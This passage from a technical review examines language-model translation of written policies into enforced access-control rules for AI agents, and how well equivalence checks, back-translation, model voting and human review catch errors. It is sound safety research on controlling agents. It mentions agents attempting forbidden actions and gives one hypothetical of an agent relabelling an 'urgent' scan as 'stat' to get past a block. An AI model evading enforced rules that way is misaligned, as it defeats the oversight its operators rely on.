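An earlier study, *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), tested whether models could translate a policy into English and back. It used 580 policies in AWS's older policy language, consisting of 41 from user forums and variations on them. A model described each policy in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. The same model, with no memory of the original, then wrote a new policy from the description, and a solver compared the two policies. The best model without extended reasoning produced an equivalent policy 45.8% of the time, and the best reasoning model, Grok 3, 93.7%.

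AutoCedar's paper cites these figures as if they described each group as a whole, but the models without extended reasoning ranged from 15.4% to 45.8%. Most of the reasoning models scored between 86.4% and 93.7%, but a Claude model scored only 36.0%. All these models are now old. The task differs from translating an organisation's handbook, because the model itself wrote the English, which was meant to be complete.

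The Claude model's result also shows that similar wording is poor evidence of a correct translation. The researchers had each model describe its rebuilt policy, then scored how closely that description matched the description of the original. Every reasoning model scored above 90%, including the Claude model, although nearly two-thirds of its rebuilt policies allowed different requests from the originals.

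Some evaluations nevertheless rely on textual similarity. Sonune, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *LMN*, had GPT-3.5 translate a university's access rules and compared the wording of the output with reference answers. One sentence in their example gives non-faculty staff access to the payroll system during working hours. One of the two printed translations replaces that permission with a rule that lets graduate research assistants use "System 8" at weekends, which the next rule forbids. If the engine denies by default, the staff can't reach the payroll system at all. The misplaced rule resembles the rules around it, so a similarity score could easily stay high, but a solver would return a payroll request as an example of a wrongly blocked action.

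Vaguer English makes both kinds of error more likely. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025), a software engineer described 47 AWS policies in loose English, and GPT-4 translated the descriptions back into policies. Most of the new policies allowed some requests that the originals denied and denied some that the originals allowed. When the engineer used a structured notation instead, such as `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`, most of the translations were accurate, but the engineer had already done much of the formalising by writing in that notation.

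A translator may also need facts that aren't in the text. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, by Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026), introduces NLACBench, a benchmark of 450 help-desk requests in a synthetic organisation with more than 1,000 users and 500 services. One typical request is "I need access to our GitLab" (a system for managing program code). To translate it, a model must work out who is asking and which of the organisation's GitLab servers they mean. The best models chose the intended permission up to 96.9% of the time in small networks, but some open models fell below 20% in large ones. Filtering the network first to the parts most relevant to the request raised accuracy to as much as 98.7%.

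A mistake of this kind can cause both errors at once. If the model picks the wrong GitLab server, the user gains access to a system they didn't ask for and still can't reach the one they need. NLACBench doesn't test tool schemas, but the drop in large networks suggests that a translator that handles a short schema well could still struggle with one containing hundreds of similar tools.

### Counting the requests in each difference

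A translation fails the equivalence check whether it differs from the gold policy on one request or on every request. If the gold limit is `amount <= 500`, the rules `amount < 500` and `amount < 5` are both classed as not equivalent, with false blocks only, even though the second wrongly blocks a much wider range of amounts. An equivalence rate of 89% therefore doesn't show how much harm the other 11% of translations would do.

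Counting the requests in each difference gives a finer measure. As a share of what the gold policy allows, the false blocks are

|G \ S| / |G|.

If refunds are in whole dollars, the gold policy allows John 500 amounts. The rule `amount < 500` wrongly denies one of them, or 0.2%. The rule `amount < 5` wrongly denies 496, or 99.2%. False permits, |S \ G|, must be counted separately. Elsewhere, the round-trip study uses a combined measure, the number of requests in both sets divided by the number in either. This would give about 0.998 both for `amount < 500`, which blocks a legitimate refund, and for `amount <= 501`, which allows a forbidden one.

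Real policies allow too many requests to list. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, use a model counter, a program that calculates how many solutions a formula has without listing them. The counter builds a machine that accepts exactly the text strings that satisfy the formula, then counts the paths through it up to a maximum string length.

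One of their examples is a policy for AWS's own support systems. In December 2021, AWS extended the policy and accidentally included an action that reads the contents of customers' stored files. With resource names of up to 100 characters, the extended policy allowed 47 actions and 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ requests. Without the file-reading action, the count fell to 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵, so one action out of 47 accounted for about a fifth of the requests. Removing a different action instead did not visibly change the total. A solver that only compared the policies would have reported in both cases that the extended policy allows more.

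AWS also uses counting in practice. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes one way Zelkova can classify a policy as public, which is to check whether it allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses. Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan later used counts to repair policies that allow too much. Their method narrows a policy until the count falls below a chosen limit, while keeping a given list of requests allowed. Like AutoCedar's floors, the list is needed because the method could otherwise reach the limit by blocking legitimate requests.

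These counts cover every possible string up to the maximum length, most of which don't name a real resource. An organisation with 40 storage folders would learn little from a total of 10²⁰⁵. Eiers and colleagues note that a user can add the organisation's real resources as a constraint, so that the counter includes only those. Even then, each possible request counts equally, however often people make it. The rule `amount < 500` wrongly denies only one amount in 500, but if the shop's most popular coat costs exactly $500, the rule could block a large share of the refunds John tries to make.

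## Checking a translation when no correct version exists

Without a gold policy, a person or a model has to check the rules against the written policy itself.

Palumbo and colleagues note that a model translating a policy into Datalog can omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or misstate a condition. Their coverage check lists requirements that have no rules, and their faithfulness check lists rules that the text doesn't justify.

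A prohibition that is too strict passes the coverage check but fails the faithfulness check. Take their rule against emailing outsiders when a message depends on both an untrusted document and sensitive data:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

If the translator leaves out `HasSecret(a)`, the engine also blocks harmless messages, such as a reply to a supplier's brochure. Coverage is still complete because the requirement has a rule, but the policy doesn't justify blocking messages without sensitive data. The translator could also make the opposite mistake and add a condition that limits the rule to messages with attachments. Secrets in the body of an email would then get through. The policy justifies every remaining block, so a reviewer who checks only for justification will approve the rule.

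Checking coverage reveals wrongly blocked actions only where a permission or an exception has no rule at all. It reveals a missing exception only if the reviewer listed that exception as a separate requirement.

### Rules that always allow or always deny

Some checks need only the generated rule and the schema, without the written policy. AgentCore's automated analysis looks for generated Cedar rules that always allow or always deny, which a solver can detect. Given a forbid rule for one tool, the solver searches for a call to that tool that the rule doesn't match. If none exists, the rule blocks the tool completely.

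Such an analysis can catch some serious translation errors. If a translator turned a ban on changing insurance coverage while a claim is pending into a ban on all changes, the solver would find that the rule blocks every change. But a rule that permits John's refunds only when `amount < 5` would raise no warning, because it allows some requests and denies others, even though it blocks nearly everything the policy allows. A warning can also be a false alarm, because an organisation may want a rule that denies everything for use in an emergency.

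A solver could also find that two rules together leave Gold customers with no refunds, as in the earlier AWS example, but only if a person thinks to ask whether a Gold customer can get any refund. AWS's guide to writing policies in English lists checking that the generated policies match the requirements as a separate step after conversion.

### Translating rules back into English

A faithfulness check compares a formula with a sentence, which is hard for people who don't read formulas. Back-translation first turns the formula into English, so the comparison is between two sentences. *Say What You Mean* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to smart homes. A template turns each generated rule into a sentence. A model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another then compares that sentence with the original. The researchers report that 96% to 99% of the rules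 were correct before verification and 100% afterwards.

The comparison can still go wrong if the judge ignores how the engine works. Cheng and colleagues describe "Children may watch television on weekends" and "Children may not watch television on weekdays" as equivalent. They aren't equivalent in an engine that denies by default, because the first permits television on weekends, while the second forbids it on weekdays and permits nothing. If a translator replaced the first with the second and the judge accepted it, children could never watch television.

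Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) tested back-translation in more detail in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. They translated policies into a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard that stores a policy as a graph of users, resources, permissions and prohibitions. For each sentence, a language model filled in a fixed form that recorded who may or may not do what, to which resource and under what condition. An ordinary program then built the graph from these forms.

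The back-translation check takes one rule at a time. A program writes the rule in English, and a model acting as a judge receives this English version, the source sentence and the two sentences before it in the policy. The judge decides whether the source states the rule, and gives a one-line reason for its decision. If it finds a mismatch, the rule goes to a person.

The researchers ran the translation system on 714 sentences from requirements documents for the three systems that also appear in AutoCedar's tests. Its output exactly matched an annotator's rules for between 30% and 64% of the sentences, depending on the dataset. But when the researchers compared the same output with the sentences themselves, they judged that 95.7% of the sentences were translated faithfully.

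Habib and colleagues made these judgements themselves, with help from a language model, in a single pass with a written guide. They graded the outputs of several systems in shuffled order with the system names hidden. This makes the comparison between systems fairer, but it doesn't correct for a lenient standard applied to all of them. Their definition of "faithful" includes translations with minor problems, such as a resource name that is too general or too specific. If a policy forbids access to billing records and the rule forbids access to all records, the researchers could count this as a minor problem, but the engine would block a lot of legitimate work. Only 77.0% of the sentences had a translation with no problem.

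Even so, the gap shows that exact-match scores are not error rates. An annotator may write `appointment_detail` where the system writes `appointment_details`, and the score counts this as a failure. Exact match can also rank systems in the wrong order. On the CyberChair document, a simpler method that was given the correct type of each rule matched the annotation for 74.1% of sentences, against 29.6% for the new system. But the researchers judged the simpler method's output faithful for 79.6% of sentences and the new system's output faithful for all of them.

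The new system made errors on 31 sentences. The most common error, in 18 of them, was recording a permission or duty only as a containment, meaning that one thing belongs to another. For example, a sentence that presents a clinician with a list of conflicting appointments gives the clinician permission to view the list. If the model records only that the list belongs to the system, the clinician has no permission to view it. NIST's engine denies access by default, so losing a permission this way causes a false block.

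The judge can't catch this error, because there is no rule to translate back. Habib and colleagues therefore added simple checks that flag a sentence containing words such as "may", "must" or "is shown" if the model recorded only containments. Together with the judge, these checks sent 75 of the 714 sentences to a person. Of those, 26 had errors, 24 had minor problems and 25 were correct.

The process missed five errors, including three of the four in which a rule had lost a condition. Such a rule is easy to accept because it still uses the words of its source. For example, if the ban on coverage changes during a pending claim becomes "users must not change coverage", the source sentence contains almost the same phrase.

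The judge did better on errors that the researchers inserted, finding 94.6% of 650. But none of the six kinds of inserted error removed a condition, and the only one that changed how much a rule covered made permissions too broad. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well the judge detects prohibitions that are too strict.

False blocks can also arise when the program exports the graph to NIST's engine, which can't evaluate conditions. In the version that Habib and colleagues recommend, the program leaves out the 98 conditional permissions, out of 715, so that the surrounding application can handle them. It keeps conditional prohibitions but drops their conditions. In one of the paper's examples, students can register, but not after registration closes. A faithful translation contains both rules, so the back-translation check shouldn't flag anything. But after export, the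 prohibition would apply at all times, and students could never register. The program would warn that the two rules overlap but wouldn't treat this as an error.

### Automated Reasoning checks

AWS sells a related service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests what a chatbot says about a policy but doesn't control tool calls. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* describes how it works. A language model splits the policy document into passages and translates each into variables and logical rules. Experts can then vet the result. When the chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the three translations and tests the conclusion against the rules.

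The main verdicts are as follows:

- Valid: the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules.
- Invalid: the rules contradict the conclusion.
- Satisfiable: the rules leave the conclusion open.
- Impossible: the premises themselves contradict the rules.

If the translations disagree too much, the service reports that the statement is ambiguous.

An and colleagues report "soundness" above 99% and a near-zero rate of false positives, which they define as statements that the system accepts as valid when they aren't. If accepting a statement corresponds to permitting an action, these false positives correspond to false permits. In an enforcement system, "false positive" means the opposite error, a false block.

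Their benchmark has 563 answers to questions about policy documents, and they tested each answer three times, which gives 1,689 decisions. The table shows how the results changed with the number of translations that had to agree.

| Agreement required | Accepted, not valid (of 558) | Accepted, valid (of 1,131) | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
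| Two of three | 14 | 191 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| Three of three | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 14.9% |

Soundness is the share of all decisions that are not wrong acceptances, so a system that accepted nothing would score 100%. Recall is the share of valid statements that the system accepts, and it is only 14.9% at the strictest setting. The closest equivalent to false blocks is the 962 valid statements, out of 1,131, that the system failed to accept. Compared with using a single translation, requiring all three translations to agree prevented 17 wrong acceptances but lost 148 correct ones.

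An and colleagues chose this trade-off deliberately. They argue that a wrong approval does more harm in a regulated industry than a delay, and that a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the system accepted from 9% to 46%. AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", but only for unambiguous translations. At the strictest setting, the system correctly classified 42.4% of all benchmark decisions as valid or not valid.

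These benchmark results come from policies that no expert had vetted. In a separate case study, the researchers tested a translation of Ryanair's refund policy on 62 statements, 44 of them valid, before and after people vetted it. Before vetting, the system accepted 11 of the valid statements and 2 of the others. Afterwards, it accepted 20 of the valid statements, still less than half, and none of the others. Vetting took several hours. Only about a third of the tests were held out, so the results may overstate the improvement.

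In the case study, Ryanair's document opens with the rule that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated aren't entitled to a refund, but it lists special circumstances later. The model translated the opening sentence as a rule without exceptions. One test statement was that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund. One rule required the refund and another ruled it out, so the solver returned "Impossible" and identified both rules.

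The solver could detect the conflict because all the logical rules have to be true together. In Cedar, the same translation might consist of a forbid rule and a permit rule. The forbid would override the permit, so the engine would refuse the refund without reporting any conflict.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes a newer feature that helps repair such rules. The user supplies the source document and a set of tests, each pairing a statement with the verdict it should get. The service proposes changes to the rules and shows how each change affects the tests, and a person accepts or discards each one. A test can reveal an overly strict rule if the policy neither confirms nor rules out a statement but the system marks it invalid.

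This works only if someone has written tests for things the policy allows. In AWS's demonstration, a test fails because the rules wrongly treat a part-time employee as eligible for parental leave. The suggested fix is a rule that excludes part-time staff. If that rule also excluded some full-time staff, the review screen would show a problem only if a saved test covered them.

The service can also produce a "Fidelity Report" with a coverage score, an accuracy score and links from each rule to the passages that support it. The scores resemble Palumbo and colleagues' two checks, expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. A single accuracy score doesn't show whether the rules are too strict or too lax. The links are more useful for finding false blocks because they let a reviewer compare each rule with its supporting text.

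### Agreement between models

Another approach is to have several models translate the policy and keep what most of them agree on. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) does this with companies' privacy policies. Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek each list the types of data that a policy allows the company to collect and the conditions for using, sharing and keeping them. The system keeps an item if at least three of the four models found it.

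Zheng and colleagues calculate how much confidence a vote should give. Suppose that each of *M* models independently judges an item correctly with probability α, and that the item is equally likely to be right or wrong before the vote. If *m* models vote for it, the probability that it is right is

1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α)^(2m − M)).

If four models are each right 80% of the time, three votes in favour raise the probability that the translation is correct to 94%, and four votes raise it to 99.6%.

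The calculation fails if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose four models translate 100 sentences, each with two possible readings. On five of the sentences, misleading wording causes every model to choose the wrong reading. On the other 95, each model is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. All four models will agree on the correct reading of about 39 sentences and on the wrong reading of about five. Nearly 12% of the unanimous readings are therefore wrong, compared with the 0.4% the formula predicts. Adding more models would raise this percentage, because they would all agree on the five misleading sentences but agree less often on the rest.

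Models can misread a policy in the same way because they learn from much of the same text and, in a vote, usually receive the same prompt and the same extract from the policy. If the extract leaves out an exception from a later page, none of them can take it into account. Zheng and colleagues call their independence assumption "idealized" for similar reasons, although they argue that models from different companies vary enough for it to be a useful approximation.

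Habib and colleagues' judge was the same model that had written the rules, so they repeated the check with a judge from a different family. The second judge caught only one of the five errors that the first had missed. Using one model repeatedly, as Mondl and colleagues' soft critic does, is likely to help even less. When Zheng and colleagues ran Gemini four times on Anthropic's privacy policy at its most random setting, it found an average of about 8 items, while the vote among different models kept 10.

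AudAgent's vote also doesn't show that the models agree on what a sentence means, because the paper counts two items as equivalent if they come from the same passage. One model could read a passage as permission to share email addresses with any company and another as permission to share them only with payment processors, and both would vote for the same item. Zheng and colleagues had no correct version to compare against, so they used the outcome of the vote in its place. Each model's score therefore measures how well it agrees with the others.

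Voting can cause false blocks by removing correct permissions. Only DeepSeek extracted the mention of temporary chats from the data retention section of OpenAI's policy, and the vote dropped it because the other three models had missed it. AudAgent treats sensitive data as a violation if the policy model doesn't cover that type of data, and it can block the action. If three models miss a permission, AudAgent can block something the policy allows, even though the fourth model extracted the permission correctly. Voting can also remove correct prohibitions, which results in false permits.

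Disagreement between translations is often more informative than agreement, because it can point to an unclear sentence. Zheng and colleagues suggest sending items with little consensus to a person. When translations differ, the Automated Reasoning service shows the user two of them and a scenario that fits one but not the other. However, its three models translate the chatbot's answer, not the policy, so their translations can match even when the solver tests the answer against a wrong rule.

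### Human review

All of these methods eventually leave decisions to people, who can also misread a rule. The Ryanair study doesn't show how often reviewers notice a mistake, because it combined reading with testing and repair. Habib and colleagues don't measure this either. Their figure of 26 out of 31 is the number of errors that reached a reviewer, and a reviewer might not have recognised all of them.

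Data from Habib and colleagues gives some indication of how reliably people read policies. In earlier work on the same documents, two annotators independently classified the type of rule in each sentence. Their agreement (Cohen's κ) was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Habib and colleagues also found 18 sentences for which the reference label named a resource too broadly. For example, one sentence allows patients to view their upcoming appointments, but its label also covers past ones. A reviewer who made the same mistake with a prohibition would approve a rule that blocks too much.

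The volume of rules also makes review difficult. From one 274-page document, AWS's system produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At an assumed two minutes per rule, reading the rules once would take about 49 hours, not counting time to consider how they interact. An and colleagues acknowledge that inspection is difficult when there are many complex rules. Automatic flags reduce the work, but a reviewer who reads only the flagged rules won't see errors the check missed. With AutoCedar, the reviewer instead approves small pieces before the model writes the full policy.

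The way a rule is displayed also affects whether a reviewer catches mistakes in it. The Automated Reasoning service offers the logical code for experts and a structured English version for everyone else. Templates produce the English, which avoids errors a language model might introduce. For example, if a policy allows exactly $500 but the rule is `amount < 500`, the template produces "less than 500" and a reviewer can notice the mistake. A language model might paraphrase the rule as "up to $500", which would hide the mistake.

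A reviewer who sees only one sentence of the source can miss an error even when comparing carefully. The faulty Ryanair rule matched the opening sentence of the policy almost perfectly, because the exceptions were elsewhere in the document. Habib and colleagues' judge, which receives only the source sentence and the two before it, could miss the same error. In the case study, someone found the mistake by testing a particular passenger's claim.

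## What enforced rules do to an agent's legitimate work

After a denial, a live agent can correct the call, look up a missing fact, ask the user or give up. The replay on the medical-records benchmark could not show how an agent would respond. Other researchers have run agents with and without enforced rules and compared their utility, the share of legitimate tasks they complete. In these experiments, the rules sometimes raised utility and sometimes cut it by more than half.

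### Hand-written rules on three benchmarks

A common objection to enforced rules is that they interfere with an agent's legitimate work. Hong and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks: the airline tasks of τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench), CAR-bench (which simulates a voice assistant in a car), and MedAgentBench. One of the researchers wrote the checks by hand and verified them against the benchmarks' data. The agent's prompt included the whole written policy whether or not the checks were active.

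The table shows the share of tasks completed on the first attempt. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the rules had no effect.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks | Without rules | With rules | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | GPT-4o | 50 | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| τ²-bench, airline | GPT-5 | 50 | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 100 | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
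| MedAgentBench, specific tools | GPT-5 | 300 | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |

Completion rose in every row, and Hong and colleagues conclude that such rules are unlikely to harm utility and may improve it. From reading the recorded runs, they suggest that checks help because an agent that attempts a forbidden call receives an error message naming the requirement it broke and can try a safer call. Without a check, the forbidden call goes through and the run often ends with the wrong result.

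These results are weaker evidence that rules do no harm. GPT-5 completed 34 airline tasks without the rules and 35 with them. The p-value would still be 1.00 if the rules had made it fail five of those 34 tasks and complete six others. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of running benchmarks limited how often they could repeat them, and that their tests may detect only large effects. On MedAgentBench, the agent completed 64% of tasks with the two general web-request tools and no rules, which is not significantly worse than 67%.

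The checks also required the agent to supply extra arguments to 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical ones. For example, the tool for cancelling a ticket also required the user's ID, so that the check could confirm who owned the ticket. Having to fill in that argument might make an agent more careful even if the engine never denies anything. CAR-bench needed no extra arguments, so its 13-point gain is the best evidence here that enforcement itself helped.

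### Customer-service tasks with and without denials

Palumbo and colleagues tested their Datalog system, FORGE, on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. Three models each attempted all 164 tasks four times with the rules and four times without them. Palumbo and colleagues call the airline policy "manually authored", but Yu and colleagues describe FORGE's policies as translated by a language model and then reviewed by people. Palumbo and colleagues don't say whether they revised the rules after seeing how the rules performed on the benchmark.

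Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. The share of airline tasks completed on all four attempts rose from 58.0% to 67.3% on average across the three models, but fell from 76% to 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

To see whether blocked calls account for these changes, Palumbo and colleagues separated the tasks in which the engine blocked at least one call from those in which it blocked none. Each pair in the table is one model attempting one task.

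| Tasks | Pairs | Success without rules | Success with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, at least one denial | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Airline, no denial | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Retail, at least one denial | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Retail, no denial | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% |

The gains come from the tasks in which the engine denied at least one action. In the other tasks it never intervened, so the two conditions should differ only by chance.

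Gemini's fall comes entirely from airline tasks in which the engine blocked none of its calls, so false blocks can't explain it. Gemini completed 38 of these 48 tasks on all four attempts without the rules and 34 with them. The fall shows how much chance can change this measure, which is also a reason for caution about the gains. GPT-5.2 went from 17 airline tasks completed on all four attempts to 31, but the engine blocked nothing in 4 of the 14 extra tasks.

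The same data put an upper bound on the failures that false blocks could have caused. The engine denied 93 calls in 68 of the 600 airline trials, and the agent still succeeded in 52 of those 68. In retail, it denied 153 calls in 131 of 1,368 trials, and the agent succeeded in 108 of those 131. Only the remaining 16 airline trials and 23 retail trials could have failed because of a false block, so false blocks caused at most 2.7% of airline trials and 1.7% of retail trials to fail. The true figures are probably lower, since an agent that attempts a forbidden action may fail for other reasons. These bounds don't count false blocks in the 160 trials where the agent succeeded despite a denial.

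Palumbo and colleagues classify the denied calls as attempted violations, but they don't report checking each one against the written policy. Some denials depend on how the engine interprets the conversation. In 22 airline denials, for example, the agent tried to add checked bags that the customer had supposedly not requested. If a customer mentions "two suitcases" and the engine doesn't treat this as a request, it will block a correct booking.

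FORGE's airline rule accepts a confirmation from any of the customer's earlier messages, whereas the program that Mondl and colleagues used for medical records checks only the latest message. This avoids one cause of false blocks, but it may let an old confirmation count for a new booking.

### Correct denials that raise the score

According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), every task in these τ²-bench domains requires the agent either to refuse a request or to make a correct change. Success depends partly on the final state of the database, so if a customer demands a cancellation that the policy forbids, the reservation should still be there at the end. An agent that gives in fails the task, but it can still pass if an engine blocks the cancellation.

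The benchmark leaves plenty of room for enforced rules to improve an agent's results. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the airline policy warns twice that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules. An outside engine adds that check. Even a rule that blocked every cancellation would help on tasks where the agent has to refuse one.

A change in the success rate therefore combines two opposite effects:

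change in success = tasks gained through correct denials − tasks lost through false blocks.

Suppose that 30 of 100 tasks require a refusal and the agent wrongly complies in 12 of them. The new rules prevent all 12 mistakes but make the agent fail 5 of the 70 tasks that require a change. The overall success rate rises by 7 points, so the rules seem to do no harm, even though 5 legitimate customer requests now go unfulfilled. Reporting the success rate separately for the two kinds of task would show this loss.

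Results for the compiler NOMOS suggest that such losses could be large. Yu and colleagues, who built it, tested its rules on the airline tasks with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent. Without the rules, the agent made 413 calls that changed data, and 359 of them violated clauses that the researchers checked. With the rules, it made 28 such calls, 2 of which were violations. Task success rose significantly, but compliant changes fell from 54 to 26, a loss of about half if both conditions had the same number of runs.

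False blocks may not explain the drop in compliant changes. An agent might give up after a correct denial, or the runs without rules might include unnecessary changes that happened to comply. With the researchers' main agent, a smaller model, compliant changes fell only slightly, from 119 to 113. The success rate alone would not show this difference between the two agents.

Some violations also don't lower the score. In 17 of Palumbo and colleagues' retail trials without enforcement, agents looked up product information before the customer had logged in, which the policy forbids. They did this 32 times in total, and 13 of the 17 trials still received full marks. Blocking these lookups would be correct, but in those 13 trials it could not raise the score and might lower it.

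### Retries that hide false blocks

An agent that recovers from a false block can still complete its task, so the success rate doesn't change. A test on MALADE, a drug-safety system, shows how easily this could happen. MALADE uses several agents to answer questions such as whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack, and one of them consults drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Palumbo and colleagues added a rule that this agent must get approval in each new session before it queries the FDA's database.

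Over 15 trials, the engine denied 40 queries. Each denial came with instructions to request approval through a specific tool and to keep trying until it succeeded. The agent did so. All 15 answers were correct, as they had been without the rule, but the average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4 and cost 7.1 cents instead of 5.9.

All 40 denials were correct, because the policy doesn't let approval carry over from one session to the next. If the policy had allowed one approval to cover a whole investigation, and a translator had mistakenly limited it to a single session, all but the first denial in each trial would have been false blocks. The agent would still have answered all 15 questions correctly, and the only signs of a problem would have been about 8 extra seconds and a cent per trial.

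A similar case occurs in one version of Palumbo and colleagues' test with classified documents. The agent had clearance only for secret files, but it began each of the five harmless trials by requesting a list that included top-secret ones. The engine blocked the request, and the agent then requested a list at its own clearance level and completed the task. The reported utility is 100%, the same as it would be if the engine had blocked nothing.

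Recovery also depends on how helpful the denial message is. The message in the drug-safety test contained the solution, and the researchers designed the approval step to test whether agents could follow it. A false block is likely to come with worse advice, because its message usually explains the mistaken rule. If a customer has already confirmed a booking in words that the engine doesn't recognise, an instruction to obtain confirmation may lead the agent to ask again. The booking goes through once the customer repeats the confirmation, but a real customer may be less patient than a simulated one.

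A retry can also complete the wrong task. If the Cedar rules block an "urgent" scan and the agent gets it through by relabelling it "stat", a benchmark that checks only whether the agent ordered the scan would count the retry as a success.

### Large losses on AgentDojo

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures resistance to prompt injection and performance on ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. For this test, they wrote one general security policy themselves and took another from earlier research, rather than translating an organisation's handbook.

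In each configuration, the agent, GPT-4o, attempted 97 ordinary tasks five times each, for a total of 485 runs. Every configuration in the table includes a prompt defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Enforcement added | Tasks completed | Runs with a denial | Completed despite a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | – | – |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 151 | 36 (24%) |
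| Information-flow policy | 33.2% | 287 | 10 (3%) |

The information-flow policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. Suppose a user asks the agent to read a supplier's email and reply to it. If the engine treats the email as untrusted, it denies the reply, and rewording the call won't help because the agent has already read the email.

The provenance policy instead checks where each part of an action came from. It can allow the reply if the user supplied the supplier's address, even though the agent has read untrusted text. It also checks whether the user asked for that type of action and, for some actions, whether the agent chose the right target. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the engine works out which file that is from the file listing. The rule as printed can select only one file, so it would refuse part of a request to delete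 the two largest files unless the user had named them.

Both policies improved security, reducing the rate of successful attacks from 14.1% to below 1%, but the lost work contradicts any general claim that formal rules don't reduce utility. Palumbo and colleagues conclude that FORGE blocked violations "while preserving task success with modest overhead", which describes their customer-service and drug-safety results well, but not the results for these two policies.

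The difference is partly due to the rules' purpose. An airline's rules describe how to handle a booking properly, so following them is part of completing the task. AgentDojo's ordinary tasks often depend on information in emails, files and web pages, which the security policies classify as untrusted. These tasks also contain no attacks, so correct denials do little to offset the losses. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer agents may recover from a denial more often, but no agent can do so if the policy permits no way to complete the task.

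On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules compiled by NOMOS reduced the completion of ordinary tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%. With only 16 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1. Yu and colleagues traced the loss to a rule that lets the agent pay only people whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, the recipient's account number appears only in that file, so the engine blocks the payment.

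This refusal isn't a false block, because the written policy contains the same restriction. Most of the losses under FORGE's two policies probably have a similar cause. They show how much legitimate work a strict policy can prevent even when the engine enforces it as intended. A translation error would add to those losses.

### Rules written by a model

Language models can write rules cheaply. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected instruction files for coding agents from 64 software projects and found 607 policies that an operating system could enforce, such as running the full test suite before committing code. An agent based on GPT-5.5 read each policy and the project's files, then wrote a rule in ActPlane's language. Each translation cost $0.028, compared with the researchers' estimate of $11 for a software engineer's time.

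All 607 rules compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. Two model-based agents reviewed all of the rules for correctness, and people reviewed a random 100. The paper doesn't report how many errors either review found.

A separate test measured false positives. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote rules for 38 of the policies without seeing the test cases. For each policy, the researchers prepared two recordings in which an agent complied and three in which it broke the policy. They replayed each recording, then let a live agent continue for up to five more steps, and a language model judged the outcome. ActPlane intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant cases (24%), and overly broad rules caused 17 of those errors. A model that judged each call separately made 28 errors.

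The false-block rate in ordinary use should be lower than 24%, because the researchers deliberately chose compliant actions that were close to the boundary or looked like violations. Some of the 18 errors may also have been warnings rather than blocks, since ActPlane can warn an agent without stopping it. About two-thirds of the clauses in the 607 translations only warn.

The wording of the feedback seems to matter too. Removing the explanations cut ActPlane's false positives from 18 to 1 but raised the number of violations it failed to correct from 28 to 87. The paper doesn't explain why false positives fell. Perhaps a warning without an explanation has no effect on the agent, or a clear explanation of a mistaken rule persuades the agent to abandon something it was allowed to do. If the second is right, the feedback that helps agents recover from correct denials also makes mistaken ones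 more harmful.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the translator could correct its own rules. They gave it evidence about the 28 missed violations, and the revised rules caught 26 of them. But the researchers report rerunning only those 28 cases. Broadening a rule is the easiest way to catch a missed violation, so the revision could have added false positives among the compliant cases.

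ActPlane improved results on complete coding tasks. A GPT-5.5 agent wrote 61 rules for 21 tasks that each included at least one enforceable instruction. The score for doing what the user asked rose by 9.9 points, and the score for implementation and testing rose by 9.7. However, the agent revised the rules as it worked, submitting 110 changes. On a safety benchmark, a separate agent wrote the rules in advance from the task description alone, and they triggered in 16% of the tasks that the working agent had handled safely without them.

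Other evidence on model-written rules is limited. Zwerdling and colleagues ran their generated Python guards with an agent on the airline tasks of τ-bench and reported "encouraging preliminary results in policy enforcement". In separate tests, the guards made errors on permitted actions, which is a reason to expect false blocks in live use. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a model wrote 16 prohibitions from the τ²-bench airline policy in a single call, and these gave the right answer in 32 of 33 handwritten tests.

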